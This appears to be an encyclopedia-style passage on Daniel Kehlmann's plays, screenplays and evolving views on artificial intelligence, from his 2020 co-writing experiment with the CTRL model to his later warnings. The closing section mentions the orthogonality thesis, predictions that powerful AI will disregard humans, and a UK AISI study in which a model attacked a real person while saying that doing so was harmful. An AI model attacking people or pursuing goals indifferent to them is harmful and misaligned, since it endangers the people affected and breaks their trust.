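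In *Daniel Kehlmann und Kurt Gödel*, a study of the play and of Kehlmann's essay on incompleteness, Nikola Mizerová (2020) considers Gödel's theorems essential to all of Kehlmann's work. This is a broad claim, since Kehlmann also writes marital comedies, but Gödel clearly belongs with Gauss and Humboldt in *Measuring the World*, who are also brilliant at one thing and baffled by ordinary life. The play won Kehlmann the authors' prize at the 2012 Nestroy awards, Vienna's main theatre prizes.

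*The Mentor* (*Der Mentor*) opened at the Theater in der Josefstadt in Vienna in November 2012. A foundation pays Benjamin Rubin, an old playwright who has lived for decades on one early success, to spend a few days coaching Martin Wegner, a young writer whom critics call a great hope. Rubin reads Wegner's new play and tells him it is bad. The audience never learns enough about the play to judge whether Rubin is perceptive or jealous. Wegner's wife begins to suspect that Rubin is right, which hurts Wegner more than Rubin's verdict.

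Christopher Hampton, the British playwright best known for *Les Liaisons Dangereuses*, translated the comedy. It opened at the Theatre Royal in Bath in April 2017, with F. Murray Abraham as Rubin, and moved to the Vaudeville Theatre in London's West End that July. Living German-language playwrights rarely have their work staged in the West End, though casting Abraham, who had won an Oscar for playing Salieri in *Amadeus*, must have helped.

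*Christmas Eve* (*Heilig Abend*) premiered at the Josefstadt in February 2017. A policeman questions a philosophy professor whom he suspects of planning a bomb attack for midnight. The action begins at half past ten and runs in real time. The professor denies everything. He knows an alarming amount about her private life, and she has read enough about state violence to turn his questions back on him. Kehlmann leaves open whether there is a bomb, so the officer may be risking lives with every minute of polite conversation, or he may be bullying an innocent woman because of what she reads. Hampton translated this play too, and the Theatre Royal in Bath staged it in October 2017.

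*Die Reise der Verlorenen* ("The Voyage of the Lost") followed at the Josefstadt in September 2018. The play is about the liner *St. Louis*, which left Hamburg for Havana in May 1939 with more than 900 passengers, nearly all Jewish refugees. Cuba let fewer than thirty ashore, although the others had paid for landing permits. The United States would not take them either, and the ship turned back. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands eventually took the passengers in, but German troops occupied three of those countries within a year, and 254 of the passengers died in the Holocaust.

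Much of the audience already knows how the story ends, so Kehlmann lets the characters know it too. They step out of the action, introduce themselves as people who really lived, and report what later happened to them. This brings a narrator back on stage after two plays without one. It also makes the suspense depend less on whether the ship will land than on how officials find reasons to refuse it.

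Stoppard adapted the play for BBC radio as *The Voyage of the St. Louis*. The subject was close to him because he was born into a Jewish family in Czechoslovakia that fled the Nazis in March 1939, two months before the ship sailed. The play suits radio because its characters speak directly to the listener, so it needs no scenery.

### Scripts and adaptations

Filmographies tend to mix the films Kehlmann wrote with those that other people made from his books. The table separates them.

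| Year | Film or series | Director | Source | Kehlmann's script? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | *Unter der Sonne* | Baran bo Odar | his short story | No |
| 2012 | *Glory: A Tale of Mistaken Identities* | Isabel Kleefeld | his novel *Fame* | No |
| 2012 | *Measuring the World* | Detlev Buck | his novel | Yes, as co-writer |
| 2015 | *Me and Kaminski* | Wolfgang Becker | his novel | No |
| 2019 | *Das letzte Problem* | Karl Markovics | original | Yes |
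| 2020 | *You Should Have Left* | David Koepp | his novella | No |
| 2020 | *Das Verhör in der Nacht* | Matti Geschonneck | his play *Christmas Eve* | Yes |
| 2021 | *Next Door* | Daniel Brühl | original | Yes |
| 2021 | *Confessions of Felix Krull* | Detlev Buck | novel by Thomas Mann | Yes, as co-writer |
| 2024 | *Kafka* | David Schalko | biography by Reiner Stach | Yes, with Schalko |

*Measuring the World* was hard to film because so much of its humour depends on reported speech, and actors have to say their lines directly. Buck and Kehlmann kept a narrator, but the film also shows the jungle itself, which readers of the novel see only through Humboldt's interpretation. The Hollywood version of *You Should Have Left*, with Kevin Bacon and Amanda Seyfried, similarly loses the novella's limited perspective, because readers of the novella know only what the hero writes in his notebook.

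His original scripts are closer to his plays. The television crime film *Das letzte Problem* takes its title from the German name of "The Final Problem", the story in which Arthur Conan Doyle tried to kill off Sherlock Holmes. *Next Door* (*Nebenan*) takes place mostly in a Berlin bar, where a film star on his way to an audition in London stops for a coffee and meets a neighbour who knows far too much about him. Daniel Brühl directed the film and played the star, who is also called Daniel. As in *The Mentor* and *Christmas Eve*, two people talk in a confined space and one of them has information that can ruin the other.

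### Kafka

The most ambitious of the scripts is *Kafka*, a series of six episodes of about 45 minutes each. The public broadcasters ARD and ORF showed it in March 2024, a little over two months before the centenary of Franz Kafka's death. Schalko, an Austrian director, had worked on the project for more than a decade, according to "Kafka", a preview of the British and American release. He and Kehlmann based the series on Reiner Stach's three-volume biography.

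They started each episode again from a different person or part of Kafka's world, rather than telling his life from birth to death: his friend Max Brod, his fiancée Felice Bauer, the family, the office, and then Milena Jesenská and Dora Diamant, whom he loved in his last years. Kafka therefore looks different from one episode to the next. In the first, Brod is the famous writer of the two and one of the few who see how good Kafka is. According to J.B. Spins (2024), an American film blog, the episode ends long after Kafka's death, with Brod leaving Prague as the Germans march in, carrying the manuscripts that Kafka had asked him to burn.

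In the series' office episode, Kafka is so good at his job at an accident insurance institute that his superiors keep him out of the First World War. Schalko told NPR that the office was in reality "a paradise" (Michigan Public, 2024), though readers usually imagine it as the nightmare behind *The Trial*.

Kehlmann and Schalko also mix Kafka's fiction into his life. In the last episode, according to the summary on Rotten Tomatoes, Kafka imagines a Baltic resort as the village of *The Castle*. A narrator comments on events, and the characters sometimes answer him. This lets the writers admit that they are interpreting, which a conventional film biography has to hide. It also answers the objections that Frank Holl and Frans Oort had raised against *Measuring the World*, since viewers can hardly mistake scenes in which characters talk to the narrator for a documentary record. The writers had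 a firmer factual basis this time. According to the New York Sun's favourable review, *In Moving Kafka Beyond the Page, a Television Series Succeeds*, Stach's research supports their liberties, though scholars are likely to object.

American critics were enthusiastic. David Bianculli (2024), NPR's television critic, ended up loving the series, above all for its loose structure and its conversations with the narrator. Kai Maristed, in *Television Review*, thought a series that could have gone terribly wrong had gone "terrifically right". Kveller's *‘Kafka’ Is One of the Most Delightfully Jewish Shows of the Year* praised its emphasis on Kafka's Jewishness, which many adaptations neglect. The novelist Ian McEwan called the collaboration a triumph, but his praise appears on the page of ChaiFlicks, the streaming service that was selling the series. German-speaking viewers seem to have found it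 more difficult. Some put off starting it, and others had to persevere after the first episodes, whether or not they had read Kafka.

### The missing Tyll series

In October 2019, at the Frankfurt Book Fair, Netflix announced a series of *Tyll* by the makers of *Dark*, its first German hit. One of them, Baran bo Odar, had filmed a Kehlmann story thirteen years earlier. *Sie sitzen daheim und denken sich Geschichten aus*, Leah Biebert's August 2020 thesis on Kehlmann's writer figures, still described the novel as "soon to be a Netflix series". Odar and his partner Jantje Friese instead made *1899*, an expensive mystery set on an emigrant ship, and Netflix cancelled it in January 2023 after one season. By late 2026 *Tyll* had not appeared, although some reference works still list it as in production. It is unclear whether Netflix has dropped the series or only postponed it.

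## How he came to write about artificial intelligence, and how his view changed

### The trip to Palo Alto

Kehlmann had written about phones and the internet in *Fame* and put a logician on stage in *Geister in Princeton*, but he first worked with a language model at the invitation of Open Austria. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Open Austria, an Austrian institution, wanted a writer and a program to write together to see whether the result could pass as real literature. Kehlmann agreed at once, reasoning that if the technology was about to make his profession superfluous, he would at least be the first to know. In *Mein Algorithmus und ich* (2021), he describes flying from New York to San Francisco on 14 February 2020, on his way to Palo Alto in Silicon Valley.

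Over dinner on the first evening, several specialists gave him a crash course. He had read books on the subject but admits he was a little slow to understand. He realised that he had still been imagining film robots, which are ordinary people in tin armour, whereas the specialists were describing something that makes predictions. Kehlmann explains the difference using the example of asking for the shortest way home. Someone who knows the town can describe the route, and someone who doesn't could predict which route a competent local would take. Either answer gets you home. He argues that a translation program works in the second way. It predicts what a person who knows the language would write, and it depends on the millions of translations that such people have already made.

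### How CTRL chose its words

The program was CTRL, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues had published five months earlier for the software company Salesforce (*CTRL*, 2019). To explain how it works, Kehlmann asks his audience to imagine a gigantic dictionary in which the entry for each word gives the probability of every other word coming after it. After the German word "Ich" ("I"), the next word is often "glaube" ("believe") or "gehe" ("go"), less often "vergifte" ("poison"), and hardly ever "Lampe" ("lamp") or "Erlkönig", the elf king of Goethe's ballad.

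CTRL does not contain such a dictionary. It works with about 250,000 tokens, which are mostly whole words if the word is common and fragments if it is rare. It also takes account of much more than the last word. After "It was getting dark, so she lit the", "lamp" is a very likely continuation, which no dictionary entry for "the" could show. Keskar and colleagues write the probability of a text *x*, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, as a product:

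p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given all the tokens before it and a control code *c* that the user chooses to set the kind of text. When the researchers entered "A knife" with the code for horror, CTRL produced text about a scream and a spider with tears in its eyes. With the code for reviews, it produced a review by a satisfied customer who rated the knife 4.0.

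A table of such probabilities would be impossibly large. Pairs of tokens alone would need 62.5 billion entries, and each further token of context would multiply that by 250,000. CTRL instead calculates the probabilities at each step, using a network with 1.63 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network predicted each next token in 140 gigabytes of text, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Kehlmann thought his dictionary would not fit on a laptop, but CTRL's parameters would, since they take up about 6.5 gigabytes.

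In a footnote, Kehlmann calls his account a gross simplification and says that the "dictionary" does not really consist of words. More importantly, he leaves out the context. A program that knew only which word tends to follow which could not tell a story, so his version makes the machine look less capable than it was.

Once the network has calculated the probabilities, the program has to choose a token. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability, but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney. If the program picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, it will sometimes get the answer wrong. If it always takes the most likely token, it answers correctly but tends to repeat itself in longer texts. Keskar and colleagues compromised by staying close to the most likely token while lowering the scores of tokens the program had already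 used.

### Two to three pages

Kehlmann and CTRL took turns writing, a sentence at a time. According to the University of Stuttgart's *An algorithm as co-author*, he once began with a beautiful day in summer, and CTRL added sunshine on the grass and flowers, "but there were no birds to sing or insects to hum". The sentence works well as a continuation, though it is slightly sinister. May (2021) describes a less successful attempt in *Can robots write stories?*, a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Kehlmann's narrator was looking for an apartment without much luck, and CTRL complimented him on his backside and his courage. Kehlmann had the narrator agree and steer the conversation back to the apartment, but CTRL produced nothing more. CTRL's training data included posts from 45 Reddit forums, which helps explain the tone.

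Kehlmann recalled in The Yale Review's *AI and the Future of Writing*, the transcript of a public conversation in April 2026, that the method worked for two to three pages before the program froze or started repeating itself. He could not write even a mediocre short story with it, only "something close to mediocre". He still found it astonishing and used it for a while as a party trick.

HLRS's *First Stuttgart "Zukunftsrede" Explores the Border between Humans and Computers*, an account by Stuttgart's supercomputing centre, attributes the crashes to CTRL's inability to keep a narrative going. That seems to mix up two problems, because a program does not crash when a story stops making sense. The crashes may have been a software fault. CTRL more likely lost the thread because Salesforce had trained it on stretches of 256 or 512 tokens. To write anything longer, it had to use a sliding window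 that dropped the beginning of the text as it moved on. Even the larger window holds only a page or two of a novel, so by the third page CTRL had probably lost the opening of the story it was continuing.

The experiment shows only how one accomplished novelist fared with one early model over a short visit, and Kehlmann himself chose which fragments to read out afterwards. Hannes Bajohr, a literary scholar who writes digital poetry, told May that Kehlmann had used CTRL as a "Kehlmann bot" and expected realism from it, when it might have been better at something stranger. He mentioned the American poet Allison Parrish, who has let algorithms invent words such as "eaurth", which falls somewhere between "north" and "east". Kehlmann did test only one kind of writing, the kind he had been asked about.

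In the summer of 2020, before Kehlmann reported his results, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many parameters as CTRL. Salesforce had put CTRL online for anyone to download, although few novelists would have known how to use it. Kehlmann was therefore not quite right when he said at Yale that nobody outside the tech world had access to language models in early 2020.

### The Stuttgart lecture

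Kehlmann gave the first Stuttgart Speech on the Future, *My Algorithm and I*, on 9 February 2021. Because of the pandemic, he spoke from the city's Literaturhaus to an online audience. Klett-Cotta published the text as a booklet the same year.

His first claim was that the program has no inner life. He used a definition that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous, by which something is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. There is something it is like to be Kehlmann's son, the chancellor or a policeman in the street, but there is nothing it is like to be a pepper mill. Kehlmann thought the same was true of the algorithm, which he called a problem-solving entity without an inside.

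He gave little argument for this. The example of the way home shows that a machine can give the right answer without understanding the question, but it does not show that the machine is not conscious. His confidence came partly from his experience with CTRL. According to the University of Stuttgart, he said in Stuttgart that he had never formed an emotional relationship with CTRL because it could not even simulate consciousness convincingly. That was a reasonable observation about CTRL, but it gave him no grounds for confidence about later models, which simulate consciousness very well.

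His second claim was that such a program cannot plan. "Narrating means planning ahead", he said, and creating a coherence that runs through all the sentences. He said CTRL could not do this "by definition", because it looked for the most likely turn in the language, not in the plot. He called it a master of beginnings and thought its taste ran more to Kafka than to Dickens.

Michael Resch, the director of the supercomputing centre, then asked Kehlmann how a novelist, who also writes on the basis of what he has read, differs from a computer that derives new texts from old ones. Kehlmann conceded that even the most creative artists have original ideas only occasionally and that human consciousness often works mechanically, HLRS reports. This weakens his contrast between the writer and the machine, since it means that much of a writer's ordinary work is mechanical too. Resch did not pursue the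 point. He believed that intelligence requires consciousness and that more computing power would not enable machines to write stories, and he proposed the term "artificial rationality". Kehlmann liked the term and promised to use it from then on, but five years later, at Yale, he was saying "AI".

*Kehlmanns Reise zu den Technologiegöttern*, a review on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, criticised the lecture, complaining that Kehlmann had made a pilgrimage to Silicon Valley apparently without asking himself any ethical questions. Philipp Schönthaler's *Wie rationale Maschinen romantisch wurden* ("How Rational Machines Became Romantic", 2024) begins a historical argument with Kehlmann's trip. According to his publisher, Matthes & Seitz Berlin, Schönthaler recalls that writers in the 1960s turned to the computer as a sober, rule-governed alternative to the Romantic poet who draws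 on his own soul. People now describe the computer as opaque and creative, as they once described the poet.

Kehlmann's language supports this reading. He compared CTRL to a genie from a bottle and found something "magical" in it, and when the story took a surprising turn, he hoped for a resolution against his better judgement. But he knew he was doing this. He spent most of the lecture trying to talk himself out of the Romantic view, and he made the very unromantic claim that there is nobody inside the machine.

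### Can a program plan a story?

The claim about planning was true of CTRL, but it is not true by definition. A program that produces one word at a time may still plan ahead, as people do when they speak. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the inside of a model while it wrote rhyming couplets. They found that it often planned, though only one line ahead. It had candidates for the rhyme before it began the line, and then wrote the line to end on one of them. When the researchers suppressed one candidate, the model wrote towards another.

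*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, shows how much the models' prose has improved. Writers trained in creative-writing programmes and several language models imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which. Expert readers clearly preferred the human writers' passages when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. After the researchers had trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages for both their likeness to the author and their quality. But the passages were shorter than the text CTRL produced before it froze, so the study is better evidence about sentences than about plots.

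Kehlmann's friend Ayad Akhtar, a Pulitzer Prize-winning American playwright, has described an AI-written work in a longer form. In April 2023 some acquaintances in Hollywood showed him a script for a thirty-minute television pilot that they had generated with GPT. Akhtar told the Yale audience that it was the most compelling script he had read in a while and did things he did not know how to do. He telephoned Kehlmann and said, "We've got three years left." Akhtar also thinks that language models still fail to grasp what a reader goes through in a long work of fiction. This is one man's opinion, and a pilot follows stricter conventions than a novel, but his reaction indicates that the script had a plot that could hold an experienced dramatist's attention for half an hour.

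In 2026, people still disagreed about whether machines could write a whole novel as well as the best novelists. Die Zeit's *Literatur und KI* (2026) asked in June whether the machine already writes better, and Tischer (2026) named artificial intelligence as the dominant theme of that autumn's Frankfurt Book Fair in *Der Riemann-Moment*.

### The warnings

By July 2024, when he spoke at a cultural ceremony in the German Chancellery in Berlin, Kehlmann had stopped treating artificial intelligence as a curiosity. The guests could have expected some praise of the arts, but he ruined their mood, as Dietschreit (2025) puts it in *„Panik wäre angebrachter*, a review of Kehlmann's collected speeches. Kehlmann told them that something was coming for which people have no adequate instinct and which does not really affect their feelings. Panic would be more appropriate, he said, than the calm with which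 they were watching a tsunami on the horizon. He was worried about democracy as well as the creative professions. He repeated the warning for English readers in an article for *The Guardian* the same year.

The Stuttgart lecture had given no hint of this view. In 2021 Kehlmann had worried, half-jokingly, about his own job and come home reassured. Between the two speeches, OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and Akhtar made his telephone call.

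Kehlmann continued to discuss artificial intelligence in public. In October 2024 he joined the philosopher Markus Gabriel for a discussion during a seminar on the limits of intelligence, announced on Gabriel's website as *Panel Discussion with Daniel Kehlmann and Markus Gabriel*. The two met again in Cologne in June 2025. The festival phil.cologne advertised that evening with Kehlmann's warning that "we can still do something about it", though probably not for much longer, and said he believed art was particularly at risk.

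In March 2025 Kehlmann appeared with Akhtar at the Deutsches Theater in Berlin, where they tried out language models in front of the audience. Kehlmann had translated Akhtar's play *McNeal*, about a famous novelist who uses AI, into German. Jeffrey Goldberg, editor of *The Atlantic*, moderated, and neither writer could persuade him that the technology would do art or society any good. According to Mäder in *The Future Of Art*, Kehlmann said that as a European he hoped for regulation. When asked which artists were safest, Kehlmann and Akhtar named comedians and stage actors. Kehlmann predicted that human-written literature would survive as a luxury product with tiny print runs. In LMU München's *KI und Literatur* (2025), the Munich literary scholar Julian Schröter also considers a niche market for AI-free books possible.

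### Yale, April 2026

Akhtar's three years had just ended, and he and Kehlmann were both still working, when they discussed AI at Yale with the poet Meghan O'Rourke on 8 April 2026.

Kehlmann said that the only interesting thing about *My Algorithm and I* was that it felt five hundred years old. The publisher had taken it out of circulation at his request. He didn't say when he had asked, but the Cologne festival was still listing the booklet in June 2025, so it may have been after that. He gave technical progress as his reason. The booklet also contained opinions he no longer held.

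In 2021 Kehlmann had contrasted prediction with understanding, but he now found it very hard to define understanding and intelligence in a way that excludes what language models do. He had been struck by a reply from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology. When an interviewer objected that language models only predict the next word, Hinton asked how the interviewer came up with his own next word. Kehlmann had been asking himself the same thing. In everyday situations, when he is not paying much attention, he now feels like a language model building sentences. He had conceded this to Resch in Stuttgart, but had treated it there as a fact about human laziness. At Yale he took it as a humiliating discovery about the mind, comparable to learning that the Earth is not the centre of the universe.

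Kehlmann only partly changed his mind about whether AI is conscious. He had been certain that it was not, but five years later he said, "I do not dare have an opinion on that". The change is consistent, because he had never had a strong argument for his certainty.

He was more worried about society than about literature. He expected upheaval in the labour market and "a terrifying source of disinformation". Above all he feared artificial friends, which would know people well, talk to them all the time and perhaps tell them how to vote. He thought that he and other novelists would soon have very few readers, as poets already do, because people would spend their time with these friends, not because machines would write better novels. When a language model engages with him emotionally, he tells it to stop.

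Rival novels by machines did not seem a pressing problem to him, since he thinks art depends on the idea that a human being is speaking to us. The blind comparison does not refute this, because its readers did not know who was speaking. It does suggest that readers get this idea from the name on the cover, and that someone could exploit it by lying about the name. Kehlmann does not want a machine to write for him, however good the result, because he likes writing.

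### Kant or Nietzsche

Kehlmann said at Yale that if progress continues at the same rate, humanity will be part of a gigantic philosophical experiment to find out whether Kant or Nietzsche was right. In his summary, Nietzsche held that the weak invented morality to restrain the strong. This is a simplification, since Nietzsche also admired an older morality of the strong. If Nietzsche was right, machines much stronger than we are will have no reason to listen to us.

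Kant, on whom Kehlmann once began a doctorate, thought that morality follows from reason and therefore binds every reasoning being, whether human or angel. His test is whether one could want everybody to act on the same principle. Someone who makes a false promise to get money fails it, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe promises and the trick would not work. A machine that reasons well should be able to see this. Kehlmann goes further and expects that machines that reason better than we do will be more firmly convinced than we are that they should not kill, deceive or manipulate us. He hopes that Kant was right and says he actually believes it, and at some moments he feels that this is our only chance.

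The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument against this hope in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that intelligence, by which he means skill at finding the means to an end, can vary independently of goals, so almost any level of it could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could use all its intelligence to make paper clips. According to the magazine Arc, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on the same premise when they predict that future systems will have little use for human beings.

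Bostrom allows that a fully rational being might recognise moral truths and act on them, but points out that a machine could be extremely capable without being rational in that sense. Even if Kant was right about reason, Kehlmann still has to show that AI companies are building machines with the kind of reason Kant meant, and he has not tried to do so.

A machine might also know what is right and not do it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that telling a model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, when asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. Kant thought that human beings also know the moral law perfectly well and break it all the time. He expected better of angels because they have no inclinations that pull against their reason. Although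 machines learned to write from us, Kehlmann's hope therefore depends on their turning out more like angels.
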